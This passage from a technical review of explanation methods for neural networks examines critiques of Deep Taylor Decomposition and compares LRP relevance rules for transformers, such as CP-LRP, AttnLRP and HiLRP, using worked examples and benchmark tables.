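If this root is fixed, the first hidden neuron's relevance is h₁ − 1. It depends only on x₁, so x₁ must receive all of it. Similarly, x₂ must receive all of the second neuron's relevance.

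The w² rule uses the nearest root instead. For these activations, the nearest root is also (1, 1), but it changes with the activations. Each hidden neuron's relevance is then (h₁ + h₂ − 2) / 2, which still equals 1 but now depends on both inputs. Every point where x₁ + x₂ = 2 is a root.

| Root in the top layer | Root chosen at the inputs | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
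| Nearest | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Nearest | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |

Every row of the table conserves relevance and uses non-negative roots. The network treats the two inputs identically, yet roots between those in the table could justify any non-negative split of the relevance between the inputs.

In practice, each named rule specifies how to find its roots, so it gives only one answer for a given network and input, but users can still choose which rule to apply. The 2015 DTD paper bases this choice on which inputs are possible, but many roots can satisfy that condition. The 2019 chapter on composites uses looser criteria, such as how widely a rule spreads relevance, and advises users to ask which kind of explanation people find most understandable. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that there is no principled way to choose.

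### Smooth activation functions

The fourth proposition concerns replacing ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, which would remove the boundaries between regions. The slope is then no longer constant, so its derivative stays in the product rule. Each further layer requires another differentiation, so a network with n layers brings in derivatives of order n. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how these chains of derivatives behave. They add that similar higher-order terms arise in transformers and in LSTMs, a type of network for sequences.

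They also warn that a good approximation might need an unreasonable number of terms. For some root points, no number of terms would be enough. For example, the Taylor series of softplus around zero converges only for pre-activations between about −3.14 and 3.14.

Smoothness also conflicts with DTD's assumption that the explained function is never negative. Every root of such a function is a minimum, and a smooth function has a gradient of zero at any minimum inside its domain, so all the first-order relevances would be zero. Montavon and colleagues say that expanding a continuously differentiable function at its nearest root gives only positive scores, but those scores are zero if the function is also never negative. DTD avoids this in ReLU networks by using the slope on the active side of the corner.

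### The test of root points

Sixt and Landgraf then tested whether the root points given by DTD's rules lie in the right region. Their network had three linear layers, each followed by a ReLU, with ten inputs and ten units per layer. The weights were random, and the biases were zero or negative, as the DTD paper recommends. They drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1 and computed the root points explicitly for LRP-0, the γ rule with γ = 1, the w² rule and the z⁺ rule. Their relevances matched those from Captum, a widely used explanation library, to within 0.00000001.

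For each root point, they compared the network's gradient there with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same region must have the same gradient, so if every root point were in the input's region, all of them would match. All four rules fell short of this, and for the γ rule only 38.70% of root points matched. Points in different regions can also have equal gradients, so the share of root points in the input's region could be even lower.

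They also checked whether moving to the root changed the network's output, since a root that leaves it unchanged cannot explain it. For the γ rule, 13.85% of root points gave exactly the same output as the original input. Some of these cases may be trivial, because the published pseudocode uses the input itself as the root for a neuron with zero relevance, so the gradient and output match automatically. If all the unchanged outputs arose this way, only about 29% of the remaining root points would have the right gradient.

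The network was small and untrained, but Sixt and Landgraf consider it sufficient because one counterexample disproves a general guarantee. They expect larger networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it on a trained network. They also counted mismatches without measuring how much relevance those mismatches misplace.

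Another problem is that the pseudocode calculates the distance to a root from a neuron's relevance instead of its activation. Suppose a neuron has no bias, an activation of 3 and a relevance of 2. In DTD's model for deep networks, its root is where the activation reaches 0, but the pseudocode stops where the activation is 1. If the experiment used the same calculation, some of the points it tested were not DTD's roots. The percentages are therefore weaker evidence than the propositions.

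### Whether relevance is a constant times activation

DTD applies its one-layer rules in a deep network by assuming that each neuron's relevance is its activation multiplied by a positive constant c. If c were constant, each expansion would be exact wherever that neuron stayed active, even if the root lay outside the network's linear region. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether c changes between the input and the root.

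Gu and colleagues had already called DTD's foundation "inappropriate" in 2018, arguing that it assumes relevance equals activation, which is true only in the last layer. Their objection is too strong, because DTD allows the two to differ by the factor c. They also proved that, under their version of the assumption, including all higher-order terms gives the same propagation rules. The first-order approximation alone therefore does not explain why DTD's maps are insensitive to the class.

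Sixt and Landgraf object, more accurately, that no single value of c can hold for every input, because a different input can produce a completely different output and so different relevances. They accept that c might be roughly constant if the root stays in the same linear region as the input.

Under the z⁺ rule, c can change even within one region. Suppose the output is max(0, h₁ − h₂), with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1. The rule gives the whole output of 2 to h₁, so c is 2/3. The table shows how c changes as h₁ falls while h₂ stays at 1.

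| h₁ | Actual relevance of h₁ | Relevance if c stayed at 2/3 | Actual c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

The network stays in one linear region until h₁ reaches 1, but c falls from 0.67 to 0 over that range. DTD's model also puts the root at h₁ = 0, but the relevance is already zero at h₁ = 1.

The size of the error depends on the path to the root. If h₁ and h₂ shrink in the same proportion, c stays at 2/3. But the z⁺ rule reaches the root of h₁ by lowering only the inputs with positive weights into h₁, so h₂ usually changes in a different proportion.

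LRP-0 has a different problem, because DTD requires the factor c to be positive. In LRP-0, c is the gradient, which is constant within a region but can be negative. In this example, it is −1 for h₂.

Conservation holds even when the value of c is wrong, because c cancels out of the propagation rule, but the error affects what the shares mean. In the example, an input that raises h₂ lowers the relevance of h₁ and should count as evidence against the output. Treating c as constant ignores this effect, so the z⁺ rule divides the relevance of h₁ as if h₂ did not matter.

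### Evidence that does not depend on the derivation

Montavon et al., who introduced DTD, do not appear to have published a reply to the four propositions. Defenders of the rules can still argue that an approximate derivation may lead to a useful method. Under the conditions given earlier, the z⁺ rule's conservation and positivity follow from its formula and do not require valid root points.

Some later theory, such as the limits on relevance scores that Binder and colleagues proved, avoids Taylor expansions altogether. In the supplement to their 2026 paper, they also limit how much one layer can amplify a relevance vector, measured by its ordinary Euclidean length. For the αβ rule in a layer with m outputs, the factor is at most

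√m · √((1 + β)² + β²)

This limit also does not depend on the weights, but it is loose in wide layers, where √m is large. The analysis of averaged heatmaps therefore uses the other limits. These results support claims about stability, but they do not show that relevance goes to the right inputs.

Faithfulness tests can distinguish between rules that DTD allows equally. For example, DTD can justify either LRP-ε or z⁺ in a classifier's fully connected layers, but Pahde and colleagues found LRP-ε slightly more faithful in all four networks they tested. Sixt and Landgraf see no way to repair DTD and recommend methods with a simpler rationale, such as finding which information can be deleted without changing the output. They also advise using several methods and several quality measures, because explanations are hard to evaluate empirically.

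DTD depends on its user's choices, but the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Integrated gradients, for example, needs a reference input, such as a black image. That choice is easy to state and vary, whereas DTD uses a separate root for every neuron, and its rules leave these roots implicit. The survey recommends that researchers report such assumptions alongside their heatmaps. For DTD, this means specifying the rule used in each layer, since the name "Deep Taylor" does not identify the roots.

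## Large transformers: where relevance is lost and which rules hold up

Transformers contain two operations that break the usual LRP rules: attention, and normalisation layers that rescale activations using statistics of the current input. A transformer represents each piece of its input, such as a word fragment or an image patch, as a vector called a token. Attention lets tokens exchange information. From every token the network computes a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. It then calculates

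A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) and O = AV

where d is the length of a key vector. The softmax turns each row of scores, called logits, into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output O is an average of the values, using the attention weights A.

The normalisation layer LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. RMSNorm, which the Llama models use, divides by the root-mean-square value without subtracting the mean. Each transformer block also contains a small fully connected network (an MLP), and shortcuts carry tokens past both the attention and the MLP.

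### Why normalisation destroys relevance

Gradient × input gives the same scores as LRP-0 in a ReLU network, but it fails at a normalisation layer. Let g(x) be the normalised vector, ignoring the learned shift and the small constant in the denominator. Doubling every entry of x doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. For any positive number c,

g(cx) = g(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, at c = 1, gives for every output j

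Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0

By the chain rule, the relevance that returns to x through the normalisation then also adds up to zero:

Σⱼ ∂f/∂gⱼ · Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0

For example, RMSNorm turns the vector (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Gradient × input explains the first output, 0.85, by assigning +0.54 to the first input entry and −0.54 to the second. Users normally add up the scores of a token's entries to get one score per word or patch, and here that sum is zero.

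The constant ε in a normalisation layer's denominator does little to preserve relevance. The share that survives is ε / (Var + ε), where Var is the variance, or about one millionth at typical values of Var = 1 and ε = 0.000001. A skip connection around the layer can preserve relevance, but many language models normalise again just before the output, where there is no skip connection.

The remedy is to treat the denominator as a constant during the backward pass, which makes normalisation linear. Each entry then keeps the relevance of the output it produces. In the example, the first entry gets 0.85 and the second gets 0. Achtibat and colleagues derive this identity rule from a Taylor expansion at zero, though Ali, Schnake and colleagues had already used it as a heuristic in 2022.

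An implementation must apply the remedy to every normalisation layer. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that leaving even one layer with its ordinary gradient forces each token's relevance to sum to zero, without raising an error. A layer is easy to miss in timm, a popular library of image models, because some of its normalisation classes don't pick up a change made to their parent class. Their software therefore stops if any normalisation layer runs without the remedy.

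They also showed that the usual tests can miss the failure. They applied AttnLRP to five image transformers that reduce the resolution of the patch grid in stages. AttnLRP has no rule for this operation. Their own method, HiLRP, adds the missing rules. The table shows the share of 100 images in which the highest relevance score fell on the object, and the total relevance at the input divided by the class score.

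| Network | AttnLRP, peak on object | AttnLRP, total relevance | HiLRP, peak on object | HiLRP, total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

On four networks, AttnLRP's total relevance was zero, yet its maps peaked on the object in at least 80% of images. This peak test is easy to pass because most of the objects are large and central. Summing the relevance reveals the problem.

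HiLRP avoids the collapse but still loses between 23% and 87% of the relevance. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the loss to the γ rule in the layers nearest the pixels, and they claim exact conservation only for the operations between tokens.

### Two ways to propagate relevance through attention

Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so a rule has to decide how to divide relevance between the attention weights and the values. Conservative propagation (CP-LRP), the 2022 method of Ali and colleagues, gives everything to the values. It treats the attention weights as fixed numbers, which makes O = AV an ordinary linear layer:

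R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

Here token j attends to token i, and p indexes the entries of a value vector. The queries and keys receive no relevance, so CP-LRP can show what information the model collected from a token but not why it attended to that token.

AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. Leaving out the stabiliser, its rules for the product are

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

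R(Vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / 2Oⱼₚ) · R(Oⱼₚ)

The argument for equal shares is that setting either factor to zero removes the whole product. The attention weights' relevance must then pass through the softmax. For logits xᵢ and softmax outputs sᵢ, a Taylor expansion at the actual input gives

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σₖ R(sₖ))

Finally, the equal-split rule divides the logits' relevance between the queries and the keys.

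To see how the methods differ, suppose a token attends to two others with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which come from logits of 1.10 and 0. Each value vector has one entry, and the relevance to distribute equals the output.

| Values | Output | CP-LRP, values | AttnLRP, values | AttnLRP, logits | AttnLRP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 3 and 1 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 2 |
| 4 and −4 | 2 | 3 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 0.82 and 0 | 1.82 |

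When both values are 4, the output is the same wherever the model attends, so AttnLRP reasonably assigns no relevance to the logits, but half of the relevance is lost. When the values are 4 and −4, the output depends on which token the model attends to, and AttnLRP assigns relevance to the larger logit. CP-LRP conserves relevance in both cases but assigns none to the logits, even when attention affects the output.

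Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss of relevance in the softmax by assigning the missing relevance to a built-in bias, just as the original LRP paper treated biases as extra neurons. A softmax whose inputs are all zero still produces equal positive weights, so part of its output does not come from the inputs. Several earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, which could make them numerically unstable.

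Another weakness of the softmax rule is that its relevance scores change when the same constant is added to every logit. Adding 10 to both logits in the example doesn't change the attention weights, but it changes the relevance of the logits from 0.82 and 0 to 8.32 and −7.50, although the total stays at 0.82. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that the rule is the same as gradient × input for this layer. The rule can therefore produce large scores of opposite sign without dividing by a small number.

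In an ablation on image transformers, Nishankar and colleagues found that AttnLRP's softmax rule kept 29% of the relevance, while CP-LRP kept 82%. They chose CP-LRP for HiLRP, although AttnLRP's rule located objects better on the standard image transformer ViT-B. This is a reason to prefer CP-LRP when the scores need to add up to the output, even where AttnLRP ranks the inputs better.

### The tests that established AttnLRP

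Later work usually starts from AttnLRP because of its 2024 results. For an image classifier and LLaMA 2-7B, Achtibat and colleagues removed inputs in order of relevance, once from the most relevant down and once from the least relevant up, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means the method separates important inputs from unimportant ones more clearly. For two question-answering models, they counted how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer in the text.

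| Model and data | Measure | Gradient × input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16, ImageNet | Area | 0.80 | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | Area | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Area | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, questions | Top token in answer | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | Top token in answer | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

On the image transformer, most of AttnLRP's advantage comes from the γ rule in the linear layers. Giving CP-LRP the same rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, so the different treatment of attention accounts for only the remaining 0.13 of the advantage. The comparison of attention rules is fairer on the language models, where both methods used LRP-ε in their linear layers.

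The improvement is by far the largest on Mixtral. Mixtral uses a softmax to choose a few of several expert networks for each token, and also multiplies activations together inside the experts, so it has more of the operations that CP-LRP treats as fixed. Flan-T5-XL has only standard attention layers, and the two methods perform similarly on it.

The question-answering test assumes that a model relies only on the words of the correct answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not quite true. AttnLRP also did not score best on every measure, since on Mixtral, AtMan, which suppresses attention to one token at a time, matched the answer's position in the text more closely, with an overlap score of 0.83 against 0.72 for AttnLRP.

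### Which word determines the verb

Subject-verb agreement provides a more precise test. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the plural verb depends on "keys", so an explanation of why a model prefers "are" to "is" should highlight "keys". *A Close Look* used about 29,000 natural sentences of this kind and explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. It considered only sentences where the model chose the correct form.

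The comparison includes ALTI-Logit, which splits the output into contributions from each layer and traces the attention part back to the tokens. Like CP-LRP, it holds the attention weights fixed, but it does not trace relevance back through the MLPs. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. The paper's "LRP" uses the CP-LRP rules.

| Model | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient × input | Random scores |
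|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.69 | 0.78 | Not tested | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| BERT-large | 0.56 | 0.64 | Not tested | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GPT2-small | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

The best method depends on the model family. AttnLRP is well ahead on Llama but behind both ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP on GPT-2. The paper doesn't explain this difference, since the three families have mostly similar components. Within each family, the same LRP method is best at both sizes.

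Plain gradient × input does about as well as random scores on GPT-2, slightly worse on GPT2-small and slightly better on GPT2-XL, so the special rules clearly matter. The simplest alternative, the size of the gradient without multiplying by the input, ties with AttnLRP at 0.78 on BERT-base but falls to about 0.28 on the Llama models.

These results concern one grammatical relation in short texts. They also depend on the assumption that a model that chooses the right verb does so because of the subject, which is plausible but not certain for any single sentence.

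### Agreement with removing one word at a time

Leave-one-out measures a word's importance more directly, by removing the word and recording how much the output changes. It needs a separate run of the model for every word, so a good approximation from a single backward pass would be useful. You et al. compared both LRP methods with leave-one-out on BERT-base, which they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using single sentences from SST and longer reviews from IMDB.

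They also removed words cumulatively, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant, and took the difference between the two results. Higher is better for both measures in the table.

| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Cumulative removal |
|---|---|---|
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 |
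| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees much better with leave-one-out on SST, but the methods are practically equal on IMDB. On cumulative removal, CP-LRP is slightly weaker on SST and ahead on IMDB, so the paper's description of it as weaker is true only on SST.

Leave-one-out also predicts poorly what happens when many words are removed. On IMDB, its score for cumulative removal is less than half that of either LRP method. A long review often repeats its opinion, so removing one negative word may change nothing even if removing all of them would reverse the model's prediction. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore does not by itself show that an explanation is wrong.

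To find the source of the disagreement on SST, You et al. replaced AttnLRP's attention rules with those of CP-LRP, first in single layers and then in growing groups of layers. The correlation improved most when they changed the middle and later layers of the 12-layer BERT. This fits their objection to the first-order expansion of the softmax, which they expect to go wrong when several logits are large but similar. It differs from the objections based on linear regions in ReLU networks, because a softmax is curved everywhere. However, the replacement also sends all the relevance to the values, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

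The equal-split rule has a problem of its own, because its result depends on the order of multiplication. Take the product of 2, 3 and 4, with a relevance of 24:

| Calculation | Relevance of 2 | Relevance of 3 | Relevance of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| All three factors at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The function is the same in every row. Leave-one-out gives each factor 24, because setting any of them to zero removes the whole product.

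You et al. confirmed the effect in a small network that classified handwritten digits with 85% accuracy. Its attention had no softmax, so they could compute either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV) with the same weights and outputs. AttnLRP's maps for the two versions correlated at only 0.79. Their correlations with leave-one-out were 0.07 and −0.07, so neither order approximated it well. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax fixes the order of the two products, so the same direct test isn't possible.

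### Relevance that belongs to a token's position

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about position. Some models add a position vector to each token at the input. Others, including Llama, use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers assign no relevance to this information.

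When a model adds a position vector P to a word vector E, they split the relevance of the sum z in the usual way:

R(P) = P / (P + E + ε) · R(z)

The total of an explanation that counts only the word's share is therefore less or more than the output, depending on the signs. For rotary encoding, the method treats the rotation as a matrix that multiplies the query or key, and assigns half the relevance to that matrix. It collects this positional relevance separately at every layer, keeps only the positive part, and adds it to the word's positive relevance.

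The next table shows results when words are added to the text in order of relevance. The first measure tracks the model's confidence in its answer (higher is better). The second is the error between the model's logits for the partial text and the full text (lower is better).

| Model and task | Confidence, AttnLRP | Confidence, with position | Error, AttnLRP | Error, with position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
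| LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | 0.779 | 0.796 | 7.63 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | 0.803 | 0.806 | 8.07 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.377 | 66.4 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.562 | 41.7 | 40.5 |

Adding positional relevance improved every score, though the gains in confidence were small. Positional relevance alone did about as well as AttnLRP, and slightly better on the multiple-choice task. This suggests that the missing relevance carries information.

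How relevance is added up matters as much as the new rules. When Bakish and colleagues stopped collecting positive relevance separately at each layer, confidence on LLaMA 2-7B fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, though the error of 7.12 was still slightly lower than AttnLRP's. Keeping only positive relevance gives the method's best maps, but their scores no longer add up to the output, even though the individual rules conserve relevance.

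### Realistic failures and internal components

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tested whether AttnLRP helps to diagnose mistakes on ordinary benchmarks. For each mistake, they found the first wrong token, chose an alternative that would have led the model towards the right answer, and used AttnLRP to explain the difference between the two tokens' logits. Words with positive relevance pushed the model towards the mistake, and words with negative relevance towards the right answer.

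They collected 926 cases in which small Qwen3 models failed at following instructions, mathematics, programming or long tasks for software agents. Fewer than a quarter had a clear pair of tokens to compare. The agent prompts averaged more than 12,000 tokens, so the method scales to long inputs.

In one case, the user asked for a travel plan without commas. Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma anyway, and the map showed that the word "commas" in the request had not counted against the comma. In Qwen3-4B, the same word had clear negative relevance. For most of the usable failures in instructions, programming and agent tasks, Tan and colleagues judged that a map of the input was enough to show what had gone wrong.

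Mistakes in mathematics were harder to explain, and a substantial share remained unexplained even after the researchers traced relevance between layers. For example, Qwen3-0.6B completed the value of 1.0175 to the power of 20 as 1.40 instead of 1.41. Neither map helped explain this error, because the maps show which digits were relevant but not how the model carried out the multiplication.

Two people checked these diagnoses, but no ground truth exists for why a model made a mistake. A perturbation test gives independent support, because hiding about two of the most relevant tokens was enough, on average, to stop the model from making the wrong choice. This shows that those tokens affected the output, but not that the researchers explained the mistake correctly.

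AttnLRP can also rank a model's internal components, such as attention heads and MLPs. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared it with other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using four models from GPT2-small to Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components and replaces the activations of the rest with those from a different prompt. With a good ranking, keeping only a few components preserves the model's behaviour.

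Their own method, which learns a ranking by training on the task, significantly outperformed every other method they tested, including a tuned AttnLRP. But AttnLRP's rankings resembled those of the strong methods, while the weaker gradient methods ranked the MLPs quite differently. AttnLRP needs no training, so it remains attractive for explaining a single prompt quickly. The benchmark measures importance averaged over a whole task, so a good result there does not guarantee a good relevance map for one sentence.

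### Covering new architectures

Most LRP software needs new code for every type of layer, which increases the risk of missing one. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which instead assigns a rule to each basic operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records these operations to calculate gradients, so DynamicLRP can follow that record backwards without changing the model.

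The record that the software keeps for computing gradients lacks some values that LRP needs. Splitting the relevance of a sum a + b requires both a and b, but the software does not store them because the gradient of the sum is 1 with respect to each. DynamicLRP postpones the split, continues backwards until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then completes the calculation. Lee and Millan Arias give an example of a rule for sums that splits relevance in proportion to absolute values, as Otsuki and colleagues did for the shortcut connections in ResNet.

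DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 architectures, including speech models and networks without attention. It ran on models with 100 million to one billion parameters. On a question-answering test, the most relevant token was in the answer for 93.7% of questions with RoBERTa-large and 95.1% with Flan-T5-large.

High coverage reduces the work of supporting new models, but it does not measure correctness. The remaining 0.08% amounts to about 25 steps, and one mishandled normalisation can remove a token's relevance. Working with single operations also does not solve the problem of multiplication order. If the rule for a product splits relevance equally, two programs that implement the same model differently can produce different explanations.

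### Depth, parameter count and numerical precision

Larger transformers usually have more layers, wider layers and more training data, and people often run them at lower numerical precision. Any of these differences could cause a poor explanation of a large model.

The evidence on depth is mixed. In the grammar test, both CP-LRP and AttnLRP did better on GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, than on GPT2-small, which has 12. But both did worse on BERT-large than on BERT-base, which has half as many layers. Depth alone also cannot explain why Achtibat and colleagues saw more noise in image transformers than in language models, since ViT-B-16 has 12 layers and LLaMA 2-7B has 32. The improvement that You and colleagues found in BERT's later layers relates to a layer's position within one model, so it does not show what would happen in a deeper model.

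Parameter count shows no clear pattern either. AttnLRP scored almost the same in the grammar test on the Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters. Tests on LLaMA 2-7B, LLaMA 3-8B and Mixtral show that the method can produce useful rankings, but these models differ in many other ways, so the results don't establish that its accuracy is independent of size. None of these papers varies depth with width and training fixed, or varies width at a fixed depth.

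Low precision appears to matter less than the choice of rule, but the evidence is indirect. *A Close Look* used double precision for most models and a 16-bit format for Llama-3.2-3B, and its scores barely depended on precision. Bakish and colleagues also tested a quantised LLaMA 2-7B, which stores its weights with fewer bits. AttnLRP's confidence score fell only from 0.779 to 0.774, but its error rose from 7.6 to 11.3. Quantisation changes both the model and the arithmetic of the explanation, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

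Numerical precision can also affect the quantity being explained. Tan and colleagues note that switching between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic can shift the difference between two logits by about 0.5. They therefore analysed only mistakes in which the wrong token's logit led by more than 1, because a smaller lead might be due to rounding.
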